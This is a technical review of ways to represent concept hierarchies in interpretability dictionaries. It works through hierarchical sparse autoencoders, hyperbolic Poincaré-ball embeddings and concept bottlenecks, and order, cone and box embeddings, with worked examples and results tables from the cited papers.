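An unstructured SAE might have the atoms dog = (1, 0, 0), setter = (0.83, 0.55, 0) and red = (0, 0, 1). Using "setter" at 3.6 and "red" at 1 reconstructs the activation almost exactly with two active latents. A code with "dog" at 3, a separate refinement at 2 and "red" at 1 would be just as accurate but would need three active latents. Training therefore favors an encoder that switches "dog" off here. An encoder row of (1, −1.5, 0) does this because it gives 3 for an ordinary dog at (3, 0, 0) but 3 − 3 = 0 for the setter. The resulting code contains only "setter" and "red", so it doesn't show that a setter is a dog.

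In an H-SAE with "dog" and "red" at the top level and k = 2, the top-level latents have activations 3 and 1. The active "dog" latent turns on its sub-dictionary, where V extracts the second coordinate, 2. The "setter" sublatent matches this value better than "poodle" does, so only "setter" stays active, and U returns (0, 2, 0). If the sub-dictionary under "red" adds nothing, the total is (3, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (3, 2, 1). The code represents "dog, of the kind setter, and red".

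The gate guarantees that the sublatent "setter" never fires without "dog", but a separate top-level atom could still represent setters in full. Such an atom would even reduce the loss, which includes a second term, with weight 0.1, for the error of the top-level reconstruction alone. For the red setter, that reconstruction is (3, 0, 1), which leaves a squared error of 4 and adds 0.4 to the loss, while a complete "setter" atom at the top level would add almost nothing. The limited number of top-level atoms discourages such duplication, because they have to cover everything in the data.

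Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. An H-SAE with 64 sublatents per atom reconstructed activations as well as a standard SAE that took four times as much computation. Part of the gain comes from allowing more latents to be active, because each of the 32 active top-level atoms can add a sublatent.

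The test across languages isn't affected by this. It used 1,000 English passages translated into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE, and the other language pairs showed similar gains. This suggests that the H-SAE has fewer duplicate latents for the same thing in different languages.

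The learned families contain several kinds of relation. One top-level latent responds to marriage and has sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce. Another represents airports, with sublatents for US airports, airport size and the word "airport" itself. "Stanford" appears under "Bay Area". These groupings make sense to a reader, but divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place in the Bay Area rather than a kind of it. The gate captures the relation "occurs only in the context of", which is broader than "is a kind of".

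### Learned links between levels

The method in *From Atoms to Trees* has the confusingly similar name HSAE, without the hyphen, and produces what its authors call a feature forest. It places the hierarchy in explicit links. Luo and colleagues train four SAEs side by side on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 atoms. Each one reconstructs the activation by itself. An additional loss, with weight 0.01, ties every parent to its children in the next larger SAE:

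‖f_parent − Σ f_child‖²

Here each f is a latent multiplied by its atom, so the loss compares what the parent adds to one reconstruction with what its children add to the other. During training, the method also replaces a random 5% of parents' contributions with the sum of their children's. Children in the feature forest are a finer substitute for their parent, so the links resemble a record of feature splitting as it happens. In the H-SAE, by contrast, a child adds what its parent lacks.

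Training updates the parent links every 5,000 steps. Each atom's parent becomes the atom with the most similar encoder vector in the next smaller SAE, except that the 20% of atoms with the weakest matches get no parent.

Luo and colleagues compare the forest with a baseline that trains the four SAEs independently and assigns parents by similarity afterwards.

| Model and measure | Feature forest | Links added afterwards |
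|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13: parent active when child is | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13: child active when parent is | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18: parent active when child is | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18: child active when parent is | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The forest explained almost exactly as much variance as the independent SAEs, so the links barely worsened reconstruction. A language model judged 5,000 pairs of features by the texts that activated them most strongly, and it found a valid parent–child relation more often in the forest.

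The improvement over the baseline is clear, but the results fall well short of a strict hierarchy. Nearly a quarter of child activations in Gemma, and about two thirds in Qwen, occur while the parent is inactive. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the remaining mismatches come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

### Gates and links together

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the links between latents, the gating and the loss. It divides one dictionary into two or four levels and gives each latent a parent, which is either a latent in a lower-numbered level or an artificial root. A latent whose parent is not the root can fire only if its parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss trains the first level to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two levels together, and so on.

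The method links children to parents according to reconstruction error. At intervals during training, it adds up the error on the inputs where each possible parent is active and divides this total by the parent's number of children. It then chooses the allocation that makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible. If three parents have totals of 12, 6 and 3 and there are four children to distribute, the first parent gets three, the second gets one and the third gets none, so the smallest share is 4. Only children that have stopped firing move. The rule sends new atoms where the most error remains, whether or not they resemble their new parents, so any resemblance has to develop through later training.

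Cao and colleagues also show why co-activation is weak evidence of a hierarchy. One latent in their GPT-2 dictionary fired on a fifth of all tokens and had no recognizable meaning, yet it appeared to be the parent of almost everything. Another latent represented time and fired on words such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children included one that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words. The problem is worse in a gated SAE, because the gate lets a child fire only when its parent does.

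They therefore add a second condition, that the parent's atom and the child's atom should both align with the true direction of the child's concept. They take this direction to be the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to detect the inputs on which the child fires. This condition isn't sufficient either. An atom for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with the direction for "Monday" than the time atom did, but it wasn't active on the right inputs to be Monday's parent.

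On GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 atoms, a much larger share of pairs met both conditions in the Tree SAE than in Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they responded to largely different inputs rather than duplicating one another. The comparison somewhat favors the Tree SAE because Cao and colleagues designed its loss to satisfy the second condition, though some of its links still fail that condition.

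### Choosing atoms one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change neither the loss nor the links. Their MP-SAE replaces the encoder's single step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks atoms in sequence. It starts with the activation (minus a bias) as the residual r and repeats three operations:

choose the atom d_j with the largest dot product d_j · r

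set its latent to z_j = d_j · r

replace r with r − z_j d_j

After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next atom has to capture a different part of the input. For the red setter, with atoms for "dog", the setter refinement and "red", the algorithm would select them in that order, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, so the order of selection encodes the hierarchy.

Costa and colleagues motivate the design with "conditional orthogonality", which requires atoms at different levels of a hierarchy to be perpendicular but lets atoms at the same level overlap. This requirement is stronger than Park and colleagues' result, though Costa and colleagues present it as a paraphrase. Park and colleagues' result is that "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird", whereas the new definition also covers pairs on unrelated branches.

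In an artificial test with 20 concepts, three parents had three children each, and the other eight concepts had neither parents nor children. Standard SAEs merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart, but it made siblings point away from each other when they should not have. The MP-SAE recovered the relations both between levels and among siblings as long as siblings overlapped only moderately. As the overlap grew, it recovered both less accurately, and eventually it kept the levels apart but sacrificed accuracy in the relations among siblings.

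On four pretrained vision and vision-language models, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the alternatives with the same number of active atoms. Its atoms overlapped more than those of other SAEs across the whole dictionary, but the ones it selected together on a given input overlapped less. Extra rounds never increase the error, so a researcher can choose the number of active atoms after training.

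These results don't establish that the order runs from general to specific, because the algorithm picks the atom that explains the most of the residual, and that atom can be narrow. If the dictionary also contained the complete "setter" atom from the unstructured SAE, the algorithm would pick it first, because its dot product with the activation would be 3.6, compared with 3 for "dog". Cao and colleagues' results on GPT-2 are consistent with this. The MP-SAE had the best reconstruction of the four designs they compared, but it showed more splitting and absorption than a plain TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret.

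### Fixed shapes and imposed trees

All of these designs require the researcher to decide something about the shape of the hierarchy before training.

| Design | Where the hierarchy sits | What the researcher fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann and colleagues) | Loss | Number and sizes of the nested dictionaries |
| H-SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Gating | Two levels, 16 or 64 children per parent, one active at a time |
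| Feature forest (*From Atoms to Trees*) | Links, with a loss that enforces them | Four levels, each twice the size of the last |
| Tree SAE (Cao and colleagues) | Gating, links and loss | Two or four levels and the size of each |
| MP-SAE (Costa and colleagues) | Order of selection | Number of selection steps in training |

Real concepts may not fit these shapes. In WordNet, "dog" is seven steps below "animal" through one of its parents and two steps below it through the other, so it has no single depth to match. An H-SAE has only two levels for the chain from "animal" to "dog" to "setter". If "animal" is at the top, only one of "dog" and "setter" can fire as its sublatent, and if "dog" is at the top, nothing links it to "animal". No design with links or gates can represent the second parent, because each atom gets only one. Learning a graph instead of a tree would remove that restriction.

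The branching number also depends partly on these choices. Each level of the feature forest has twice as many atoms as the one before, and a fifth of them have no parent, so the average parent has 1.6 children regardless of the data. When Luo and colleagues limited parents to two children, the average mismatch between parents and their children rose from 21.3 to 22.8, and they conclude that concepts naturally split into more than two. But the mismatch was 36.1 when links were added after training, so by this measure the binary tree is nearly as good, and the evidence about how many ways concepts naturally split is weak.

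A more serious objection is that training can produce a tree from data that has none. Jenatton and colleagues observed that learned atoms "self-organize" to match whatever hierarchy the penalty prescribes. They counted this as an advantage, and it is one for compressing images, but it makes a tidy tree of atoms weak evidence of a tree in the network being interpreted. Ordinary SAEs already split structureless clouds of points into finer and finer latents, and a design with built-in parents would label those latents as children.

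The data still partly shapes the outcome. When Muchane and colleagues trained an H-SAE on Gemma's unembedding vectors, most sublatents were only weakly active, and the strongly active ones tended to be relevant. For example, "Chicago" activated a latent for US states and, beneath it, a sublatent for Midwestern states. Luo and colleagues found that forcing every atom to have a parent increased the mismatch from 21.3 to 24.0, which suggests some atoms don't belong in the tree. A more direct test would be to train each design on artificial data with no hierarchy and count how many convincing families it returns.

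A tree that is too rigid can also leave latents unused. Cao and colleagues report that the Tree SAE has more dead latents than other SAEs, because a child under an unsuitable parent can rarely fire. Halfway through training, they move the remaining dead latents to the root, where no gate applies, and they suggest softer gates as a better remedy.

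## The view that hierarchy calls for hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic space can represent a hierarchy without fixing the tree's shape before training. Its volume grows exponentially with distance from the center, which leaves room for trees of any depth. A concept's distance from the center can represent its depth on a continuous scale. Supporters of this view expect concepts in this space to form a hierarchy, with general concepts near the center and specific ones near the edge.

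### The Poincaré ball

A flat map can't show hyperbolic space at its true scale, just as it can't show the whole Earth without stretching some regions. The Poincaré ball is a map that fits all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, chose it because its distance formula suits training by gradient descent:

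d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here ‖u‖ is the ordinary length of the vector u, and arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. As a point approaches the edge, its factor in the denominator approaches zero and its distance from any fixed point grows without limit. A step from the center to length 0.09 covers a hyperbolic distance of 0.18. A step of the same ordinary length, outward from 0.9 to 0.99, covers 2.35, 13 times as far.

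The table applies the formula to two points equally far from the center, in perpendicular directions. The last column compares the direct route between them with the route through the center.

| Length of each point | Distance to center | Distance between the points | Direct route as share of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 9.89 | 93% |

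In Euclidean space, the last column would be 71% at every length. In a tree it would be 100%, because the only path between two leaves on different branches goes up to their common ancestor and down again. Points near the edge of the ball therefore behave almost like the leaves of a tree.

Hyperbolic space also has enough room for all of a tree's leaves. The circumference of a hyperbolic circle of radius r is 2π sinh r, while a flat circle's is 2πr. Suppose a binary tree has its root at the center and each level lies one unit farther out. The tenth level has 1,024 nodes. At radius 10, a flat circle has a circumference of 63, or 0.06 units per node, while a hyperbolic circle has a circumference of about 69,000, or 68 units per node. Euclidean space can also fit the tree, but it needs more dimensions.

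These numbers assume a curvature of −1. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) writes the curvature as −1/r², where r is a scale parameter. As r grows, the space becomes flatter and approaches Euclidean space. Many recent systems use the Lorentz model, which represents the same space as a bowl-shaped surface in a space with one extra dimension.

### Five dimensions against two hundred

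Nickel and Kiela tested the ball on the 82,115 nouns in WordNet. They paired every noun with all of its ancestors, not only its direct parents, which gave 743,241 pairs. They then gave each noun a point and moved the points to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ log [ e^(−d(u, v)) / Σ e^(−d(u, v′)) ]

The outer sum runs over the related pairs (u, v). The inner sum runs over v and ten randomly chosen nouns unrelated to u. If "dog" is at distance 1 from "animal" and at distance 5 from each of the ten unrelated nouns, the fraction is 0.85 and the pair adds 0.17 to the loss. If all eleven nouns were at distance 1, the fraction would be 1/11 and the pair would add 2.4.

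The distance is symmetric, so the loss doesn't specify which noun in a pair is the parent. That order comes from the shape of the space. "Animal" appears in thousands of pairs and has to be fairly close to all of its partners, which is easiest near the center. "Dog" has far fewer partners, so it can move outward. Nickel and Kiela start all the points close to the center and multiply each gradient by (1 − ‖θ‖²)²/4, where θ is the point's position, so steps on the map shrink towards the edge.

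To evaluate the result, they ranked each noun's true partner by distance among all the nouns unrelated to that noun. A perfect score is 1 for both mean rank and mean average precision (MAP).

| Dimensions | Euclidean mean rank | Euclidean MAP | Poincaré mean rank | Poincaré MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,542.3 | 0.024 | 4.9 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 2,286.9 | 0.059 | 4.0 | 0.851 |
| 20 | 1,685.9 | 0.087 | 3.8 | 0.855 |
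| 50 | 1,281.7 | 0.140 | 4.0 | 0.860 |
| 100 | 1,187.3 | 0.162 | 3.9 | 0.857 |
| 200 | 1,157.3 | 0.168 | 3.8 | 0.870 |

By this measure, 5 hyperbolic dimensions are far better than 200 Euclidean ones. The same was true for links that Nickel and Kiela left out of training, where the ball had a MAP of 0.825 with 5 dimensions and Euclidean space had 0.490 with 200. The five-dimensional points also gave a usable measure of how far one noun is a type of another. Nickel and Kiela scored each pair of nouns by the distance between them and by which was nearer the center. On HyperLex, a set of 2,163 noun pairs that people rated for this relation, the scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.39 for the Euclidean version.

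Nickel and Kiela's results on other data are less one-sided. They also embedded four co-authorship networks of scientists. On the astrophysics network, which has the most links, the ball clearly beat Euclidean space with 10 dimensions (0.703 against 0.376), but the two were nearly equal with 100 (0.990 against 0.989). Extra dimensions should help Euclidean space in this way, so it is odd that they helped so little on WordNet.

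### A handicapped baseline

Bansal and Benton (2021) failed to replicate the WordNet result. In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, they repeated the reconstruction test and found that Euclidean embeddings matched Poincaré embeddings at about 50 dimensions and beat them above that. They suspect that the original Euclidean baseline kept its points within length 1, a limit that the Poincaré ball needs but Euclidean space doesn't.

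Limiting points to the unit ball would hurt Nickel and Kiela's Euclidean baseline, which uses squared distance. In many dimensions, two random points on the ball's surface have a squared distance of about 2. Even if "dog" and "animal" were at the same point, the fraction in the loss would be only 1/(1 + 10e⁻²), or 0.42. Without the limit, unrelated nouns can move farther apart and the fraction can approach 1.

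In the replication, hyperbolic space keeps an advantage in low dimensions, but there specific concepts crowd against the edge and require high numerical precision. The advantage matters less for an interpretability dictionary because the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It could still be useful inside a small subspace, such as the four or eight dimensions that Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE reserves for a parent's children, though each of those subspaces holds a single level of the hierarchy rather than a deep tree.

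### Hierarchy from text

WordNet provides a hierarchy, but language models learn from text that doesn't mark which words are general. Dhingra, Shallue and colleagues (2018) tested whether a hierarchy would emerge from text alone in *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces*. They assumed that general words appear in a wider range of contexts than specific ones. They linked words that occur near each other in a corpus of 17 million tokens, then embedded the resulting network in the ball with Nickel and Kiela's loss.

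The words spread outward mainly in order of rarity, with a correlation of 0.77 between a word's rarity and its distance from the center. "Dog" was closer to the center than "bulldogs", as a hierarchy requires, but "great" was also closer than "greatness", which is not a kind of great. "Banks" was farther out than "bankruptcy", although "banks" is more common and is only the plural of "bank".

With 100 dimensions, the hyperbolic vectors had a correlation of 0.25 with the HyperLex ratings, compared with 0.14 for word2vec vectors. The hyperbolic vectors did much worse on a test of how similar people think two words are (0.46 against 0.69). The gain on HyperLex may not reflect hierarchy, because a simple rule that compares how often the two words occur reached 0.28, higher than any of the hyperbolic vectors.

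Hyperbolic distance was also a poor way to find related words. Points near the center are fairly close to everything, so the nearest neighbors of most words were common words such as numbers and quantifiers. Dhingra and colleagues compared angles instead, as researchers usually do with Euclidean vectors.

The results for sentences were also mixed. Dhingra and colleagues trained a sentence encoder with each kind of geometry. The hyperbolic version was better at predicting missing words, but the two performed about equally on five of six classification tasks. The exception was judging whether a phrase expresses a positive or negative opinion. The best evidence of hierarchy was that phrases higher in a sentence's parse tree lay farther from the center, with a correlation of 0.67, though the encoder was never given parse trees. Phrases higher in the tree are also longer, which could explain some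 of the correlation.

Yang and colleagues report a similar frequency pattern in existing language models. Embeddings of frequent tokens such as "the" and "that" lie near the origin, and those of rarer tokens such as "apple" and "dog" lie farther out. This resembles the layout of a hyperbolic embedding and is part of their case for fine-tuning language models in hyperbolic space. But the pattern isn't by itself evidence of a concept tree, because "the" is not an ancestor of "dog".

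### Concept bottlenecks with cones

The closest uses of hyperbolic space in interpretability so far involve images. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "building", and then predicts a label from those scores alone. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) builds one, called HypCBM, on HyCoCLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared hyperbolic space. For most of the datasets, a language model wrote the list of concepts for each class. HypCBM's concepts are fixed in advance, whereas an SAE has to discover its concepts.

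HyCoCLIP's training encourages specific items to fall inside a cone that starts at the more general concept and opens away from the center. HypCBM uses these cones to score an image:

a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

Here φ is the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the image, ω is half the cone's opening angle, and η sets how far outside the cone an image can be and still count. Concepts farther from the center have narrower cones. With the constants in the paper, ω is about 30 degrees for a concept of length 0.5 and about 15 degrees for one of length 1. If η is 1.5 and an image is 30 degrees off the axis of both cones, the shorter, more general concept scores about 0.5 and the longer, more specific one scores 0. Uyterlinde and colleagues remove the concepts nearest the center, such as "object", because their cones would include almost every image.

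The main comparison is with LF-CBM, an earlier method that scores concepts by cosine similarity and usually uses CLIP, a Euclidean model of images and text. For this comparison, CLIP and HyCoCLIP were trained on the same 20 million image–text pairs. The table gives percent accuracy with about 10 active concepts per image, then the best accuracy with any number of active concepts.

| Scoring method and model | CIFAR-100 (objects) | SUN397 (scenes) | ImageNet (objects) |
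|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM on CLIP | 48.9 / 67.9 | 53.4 / 70.5 | 15.3 / 55.3 |
| LF-CBM on HyCoCLIP | 34.6 / 69.5 | 44.2 / 72.1 | 15.5 / 57.9 |
| HypCBM on HyCoCLIP | 54.4 / 72.2 | 58.3 / 72.3 | 34.6 / 58.1 |

With 10 concepts, HypCBM more than doubles accuracy on ImageNet. Without a limit on the number of concepts, the scoring method barely changes accuracy on SUN397 or ImageNet when both methods use HyCoCLIP. The benefit is therefore that HypCBM needs fewer concepts, which is useful because a person can read only a few.

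HypCBM's activations also follow the hierarchy more often. On 1,503 parent–child pairs from SUN397, at the loosest value of η, the parent was active in 84% of the cases where the child was, compared with 63% for LF-CBM on CLIP. At the strictest value, the figures were 17% and 8%, so about five in six of HypCBM's child activations occurred without the parent, although Uyterlinde and colleagues call the activations "hierarchically consistent by construction".

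The cones let users edit a whole branch at once, because turning off a parent concept in HypCBM also turns off the concepts inside its cone. In a simulation of users correcting mistakes, this fixed 19% more wrong predictions than the same procedure with LF-CBM. Giving LF-CBM parent links from WordNet didn't help, partly because only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appear in WordNet.

### The role of training

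HypCBM depends on an encoder trained in hyperbolic space. Uyterlinde and colleagues tried mapping ordinary CLIP vectors into hyperbolic space instead. CLIP vectors all have the same length, so every concept landed at the same distance from the center and had a cone of the same width. With 50 concepts on SUN397, accuracy was 52%, compared with 70% for HyCoCLIP.

Hyperbolic training was not enough by itself either. MERU, an earlier hyperbolic model, learned to place images under their captions but not specific concepts under general ones, and it reached only 51% in the same test. *Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when measuring how far a model's wrong answers are from the right ones in ImageNet's class hierarchy. On this measure, where lower is better, MERU scored 3.63, Euclidean CLIP 3.60, and ATMG, another hyperbolic model, 4.19. HyCoCLIP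 scored 3.17 and its successor UNCHA 2.94, but both also learn from image regions matched with phrases, so their better scores could come from this extra supervision.

A Euclidean model can also learn hierarchy from its training. Uyterlinde and colleagues compared HypCBM with a Euclidean version of CLIP that was trained further to recognize which texts are more general. Across two datasets and four values of η, each model had higher parent–child consistency in four of the eight comparisons. The Euclidean model had 20 times as much training data but was much less accurate when the number of concepts was small.

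Some of HypCBM's advantage may be unrelated to hierarchy. On a dataset of bird species, the concepts are visual attributes such as "spotted wing", which mostly don't form parent–child pairs. HypCBM still had 20.8% accuracy with 10 concepts, compared with 11.0% for LF-CBM on CLIP. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the effects of the geometry and the scoring method. They suggest comparing encoders that differ in geometry but share a training objective.

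### Extracting concepts from one image

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability*, use an ordinary CLIP text encoder and learn how to map its output into the ball. Their method, HyperExpress, takes a single image and learns artificial words for the objects in it and for attributes such as color and material. A text-to-image model can then use those words to generate new images. HyperExpress multiplies each encoded word by a learned matrix and applies the exponential map:

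exp₀(x) = tanh(‖x‖/2) · x/‖x‖

This keeps the vector's direction and shrinks its length to less than 1. The learned matrix can give different words vectors of different lengths, which avoids the problem with plain CLIP vectors. One part of the loss places an object's word closer to a description of the object than its attribute words are. Another penalizes attributes that fall outside the object's cone.

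HyperExpress was better than ICE, a Euclidean method for the same task, at keeping concepts distinct, with an accuracy of 0.50 against 0.33. It was worse at reproducing the original, with a similarity of 0.70 against 0.74 for individual concepts. The ablation removes parts of the method but doesn't test the same losses in Euclidean space, so it is unclear how much the hyperbolic space contributes. The hierarchy also differs in kind from WordNet's, since being gold is an attribute of a robot, not a type of robot.

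The last step of HyperExpress is the most relevant to dictionaries. To combine "robot", "metal" and "gold" into a golden metal robot, HyperExpress has to add their vectors. Ordinary addition doesn't work in hyperbolic space, so it projects the concepts using horospheres, which are surfaces within hyperbolic space that have zero curvature of their own. An SAE decoder also adds its atoms, so a hyperbolic SAE would need its own way to combine them and map the result back to the network's activations.

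### No hyperbolic SAE for language models

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to December 2026 found no hyperbolic SAE trained on language-model activations. Designs meant to capture hierarchy still use Euclidean space, including Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE and all six SAE types that Grandien and colleagues compared in June 2026.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) argues for abandoning flat dictionaries, but for a reason other than hierarchy. It finds that SAE performance varies across layers with the curvature and dimension of the cloud of activations, and argues that sums of straight atoms can't follow a curved cloud. It suggests using a collection of local maps instead, each covering one patch of the cloud. A cloud can be curved without containing a hierarchy, as with the circle formed by the weekdays, so this argument doesn't favor hyperbolic space in particular.

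The blog post *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* describes the nearest experiment on language models. It maps 3,584-dimensional activations from two models into either five-dimensional Euclidean space or a five-dimensional Poincaré ball, and trains small probes to read information from the result. The probes don't learn a dictionary. The data consists of 1,000 logic problems whose steps form unbranched chains. A chain fits on a straight line, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's concepts need the extra room that hyperbolic space provides.

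## The view that concepts are regions that contain one another

Hyperbolic distance, like Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, is symmetric. "Dog" is exactly as far from "animal" as "animal" is from "dog", so the distance between them doesn't show that every dog is an animal while most animals are not dogs. In the fourth view, a concept is a region of space, and "every dog is an animal" means that the region for "dog" lies inside the region for "animal". Because containment runs one way, it represents this relation directly, without inferring it from each concept's distance to the center. Containment also carries over from level to level, since anything inside "dog" is also inside "animal". A region can lie inside several others, so a concept can have more than one parent.

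### Order embeddings

*Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015) presents the simplest version. It gives each concept a vector of non-negative numbers. One concept counts as more general than another if none of its coordinates is larger, so the origin is the most general concept. Each vector also defines a region containing all points whose coordinates are at least as large as its own. In two dimensions, this region is a quadrant that opens upwards and to the right.

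Training satisfies these inequalities only approximately, so Vendrov and colleagues penalize violations:

E(child, parent) = ‖max(0, parent − child)‖²

Suppose animal = (1, 1) and dog = (2, 3). Then parent − child is (−1, −2), the maximum with zero is (0, 0), and the penalty is 0. With the roles reversed, the difference is (1, 2) and the penalty is 5. Once a true pair's penalty is 0, the pair adds nothing to the loss, so "dog" can move anywhere within the quadrant of "animal". A loss based on distance would keep drawing the two together. Training also makes false pairs by replacing one concept in a true pair with a random one, and pushes their penalty above a fixed margin.

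Vendrov and colleagues tested a model with 50-dimensional vectors on WordNet, holding out 4,000 of its roughly 838,000 noun-ancestor pairs. The model distinguished true pairs from false ones with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% when they replaced the penalty with cosine distance. This is good evidence that direction matters. But most of the held-out pairs follow from the others by transitivity, and a program that only chained the known links together, without learning, reached 88.2%.

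Using a directional measure instead of cosine distance made less difference in a test that matched images with captions. Vendrov and colleagues placed captions above images, because a caption leaves out most of an image's detail. Their measure ranked the correct caption first in 46.7% of searches, compared with 45.4% for cosine distance. When they placed images above captions instead, the figure fell to 11.2%. All the vectors in the test had length 1, so no caption could lie exactly above its image, and the order was only approximate.

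### Quadrants that always overlap

Any two quadrants overlap, because a point with large enough coordinates belongs to both. An order embedding can therefore express that every dog is an animal, but not that no dog is a plant.

*Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows how this goes wrong in a probabilistic version that Lai and Hockenmaier proposed in 2017. In that version, a concept with vector x has probability exp(−Σ x_i), and the joint probability of two concepts comes from applying the same formula to the larger of their values in each coordinate. Let dog = (1, 2) and plant = (2, 0.5). The probability of "dog" is e⁻³, or 0.05. The probability of "dog" given "plant" is e⁻⁴ / e⁻²·⁵, or 0.22, so learning that something is a plant makes it more than four times as likely to be a dog. Vilnis and colleagues prove that no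 choice of vectors can make two concepts negatively correlated under this or any other probability measure that treats the coordinates independently.

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, also object to the heavy overlap. They replace the quadrants with the kind of cones that Uyterlinde and colleagues' concept bottleneck model uses. In the Poincaré ball, a cone with its tip at x has a half-angle of

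ψ(x) = arcsin(K (1 − ‖x‖²) / ‖x‖)

With K = 0.1, the half-angle is 82 degrees for a point at length 0.1, 9 degrees at 0.5 and about 1 degree at 0.9. With this formula, if a cone's tip lies inside another cone, the whole cone does too, so the relation is transitive. No such cones exist near the center, so Ganea and colleagues keep all points outside a small ball around it.

Ganea and colleagues trained on every direct WordNet link plus a varying share of the indirect ones, such as "dog" to "animal". With ten dimensions and half of the indirect links, the cones had an F1 score of 94.4%, compared with 85.3% for Poincaré embeddings and 84.1% for order embeddings. With no indirect links, the cones scored 32.2%, lower than order embeddings at 43.0%.

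The hyperbolic cones' advantage at the higher setting seems to come more from a good starting layout than from the curvature of the space in which they were trained. Euclidean cones reached only 81.6%, but each kind of cone started training from an embedding in its own space. When Ganea and colleagues started the Euclidean cones from the Poincaré embedding instead, those cones performed as well as the hyperbolic ones.

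### Boxes

Vilnis and colleagues' own solution is to give each region an upper limit as well as a lower one in every dimension, which turns the quadrant into a box. A child's box should lie inside its parent's. The volume of a box, as a share of the whole space, is the probability of the concept, and overlaps give conditional probabilities:

P(a | b) = Vol(a ∩ b) / Vol(b)

Take three boxes in two dimensions:

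| Concept | Box | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| animal | [0, 8] × [0, 8] | 64 |
| dog | [1, 3] × [2, 6] | 8 |
| pet | [2, 7] × [1, 5] | 20 |

The box for "dog" lies entirely inside "animal", so their overlap is the whole "dog" box and P(animal | dog) = 8/8 = 1, while P(dog | animal) = 8/64 = 1/8. "Dog" and "pet" overlap in [2, 3] × [2, 5], which has volume 3, so P(pet | dog) = 3/8. A tree cannot represent this partial overlap, where some dogs are pets and some are not. Boxes can also exclude each other. If "cat" is [4, 6] × [3, 7], it shares no points with "dog", so P(cat | dog) = 0.

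Because the boxes define a full probability distribution, they give probabilities involving several concepts at once. Vilnis and colleagues trained two-dimensional boxes on an invented ontology of 19 concepts, using only single and pairwise probabilities. The model gave "grizzly bear" a probability of 0.12. That probability rose to 0.29 given "omnivore" and to 0.38 given "omnivore" and "brown", but fell to zero given "omnivore" and "white".

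Boxes are less suited to "or" and "not". The space outside a box is not a box, and the union of two boxes usually isn't one either. The smallest box that holds both "dog" and "cat" is [1, 6] × [2, 7], which has a volume of 25, but the "dog" and "cat" boxes fill only 16 of it. If a parent's children are scattered, its box must include space that belongs to none of them.

On Vendrov and colleagues' WordNet test, 50-dimensional boxes reached 92.2% accuracy, while 100-dimensional probabilistic order embeddings, which have the same number of parameters, reached 91.7%. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) instead represents each concept as a probability density that encloses its children's densities, and reports 92.3%. These differences are too small to show which kind of region is best.

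### The missing gradient

Boxes are harder to train than these scores suggest. Gradient descent can improve a box only if a small change to it changes the loss. In each dimension, the length of the overlap between two boxes is

max(min(upper limits) − max(lower limits), 0)

Suppose training starts with "dog" at [9, 11] in the first dimension, outside the interval [0, 8] of "animal". The formula gives max(8 − 9, 0) = 0. Moving "dog" to [8.9, 10.9] still gives 0, so the gradient is zero and the two boxes stay apart. *Modeling Fine-Grained Entity Types with Box Embeddings* (2021) points out that boxes completely inside others also cause trouble. If "dog" is at [1, 3], the overlap is 3 − 1 = 2 for any limits of "animal" that contain "dog", so "animal" receives no gradient.

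Vilnis and colleagues handled disjoint boxes with a substitute loss that shrinks the smallest box enclosing both. In 2019, Li and co-workers smoothed the boxes' edges instead. *Faithiful Embeddings for EL++ Knowledge Bases* (2022), which uses boxes for formal ontologies, gives the resulting replacement for max(x, 0):

softplus_t(x) = t log(1 + e^(x/t))

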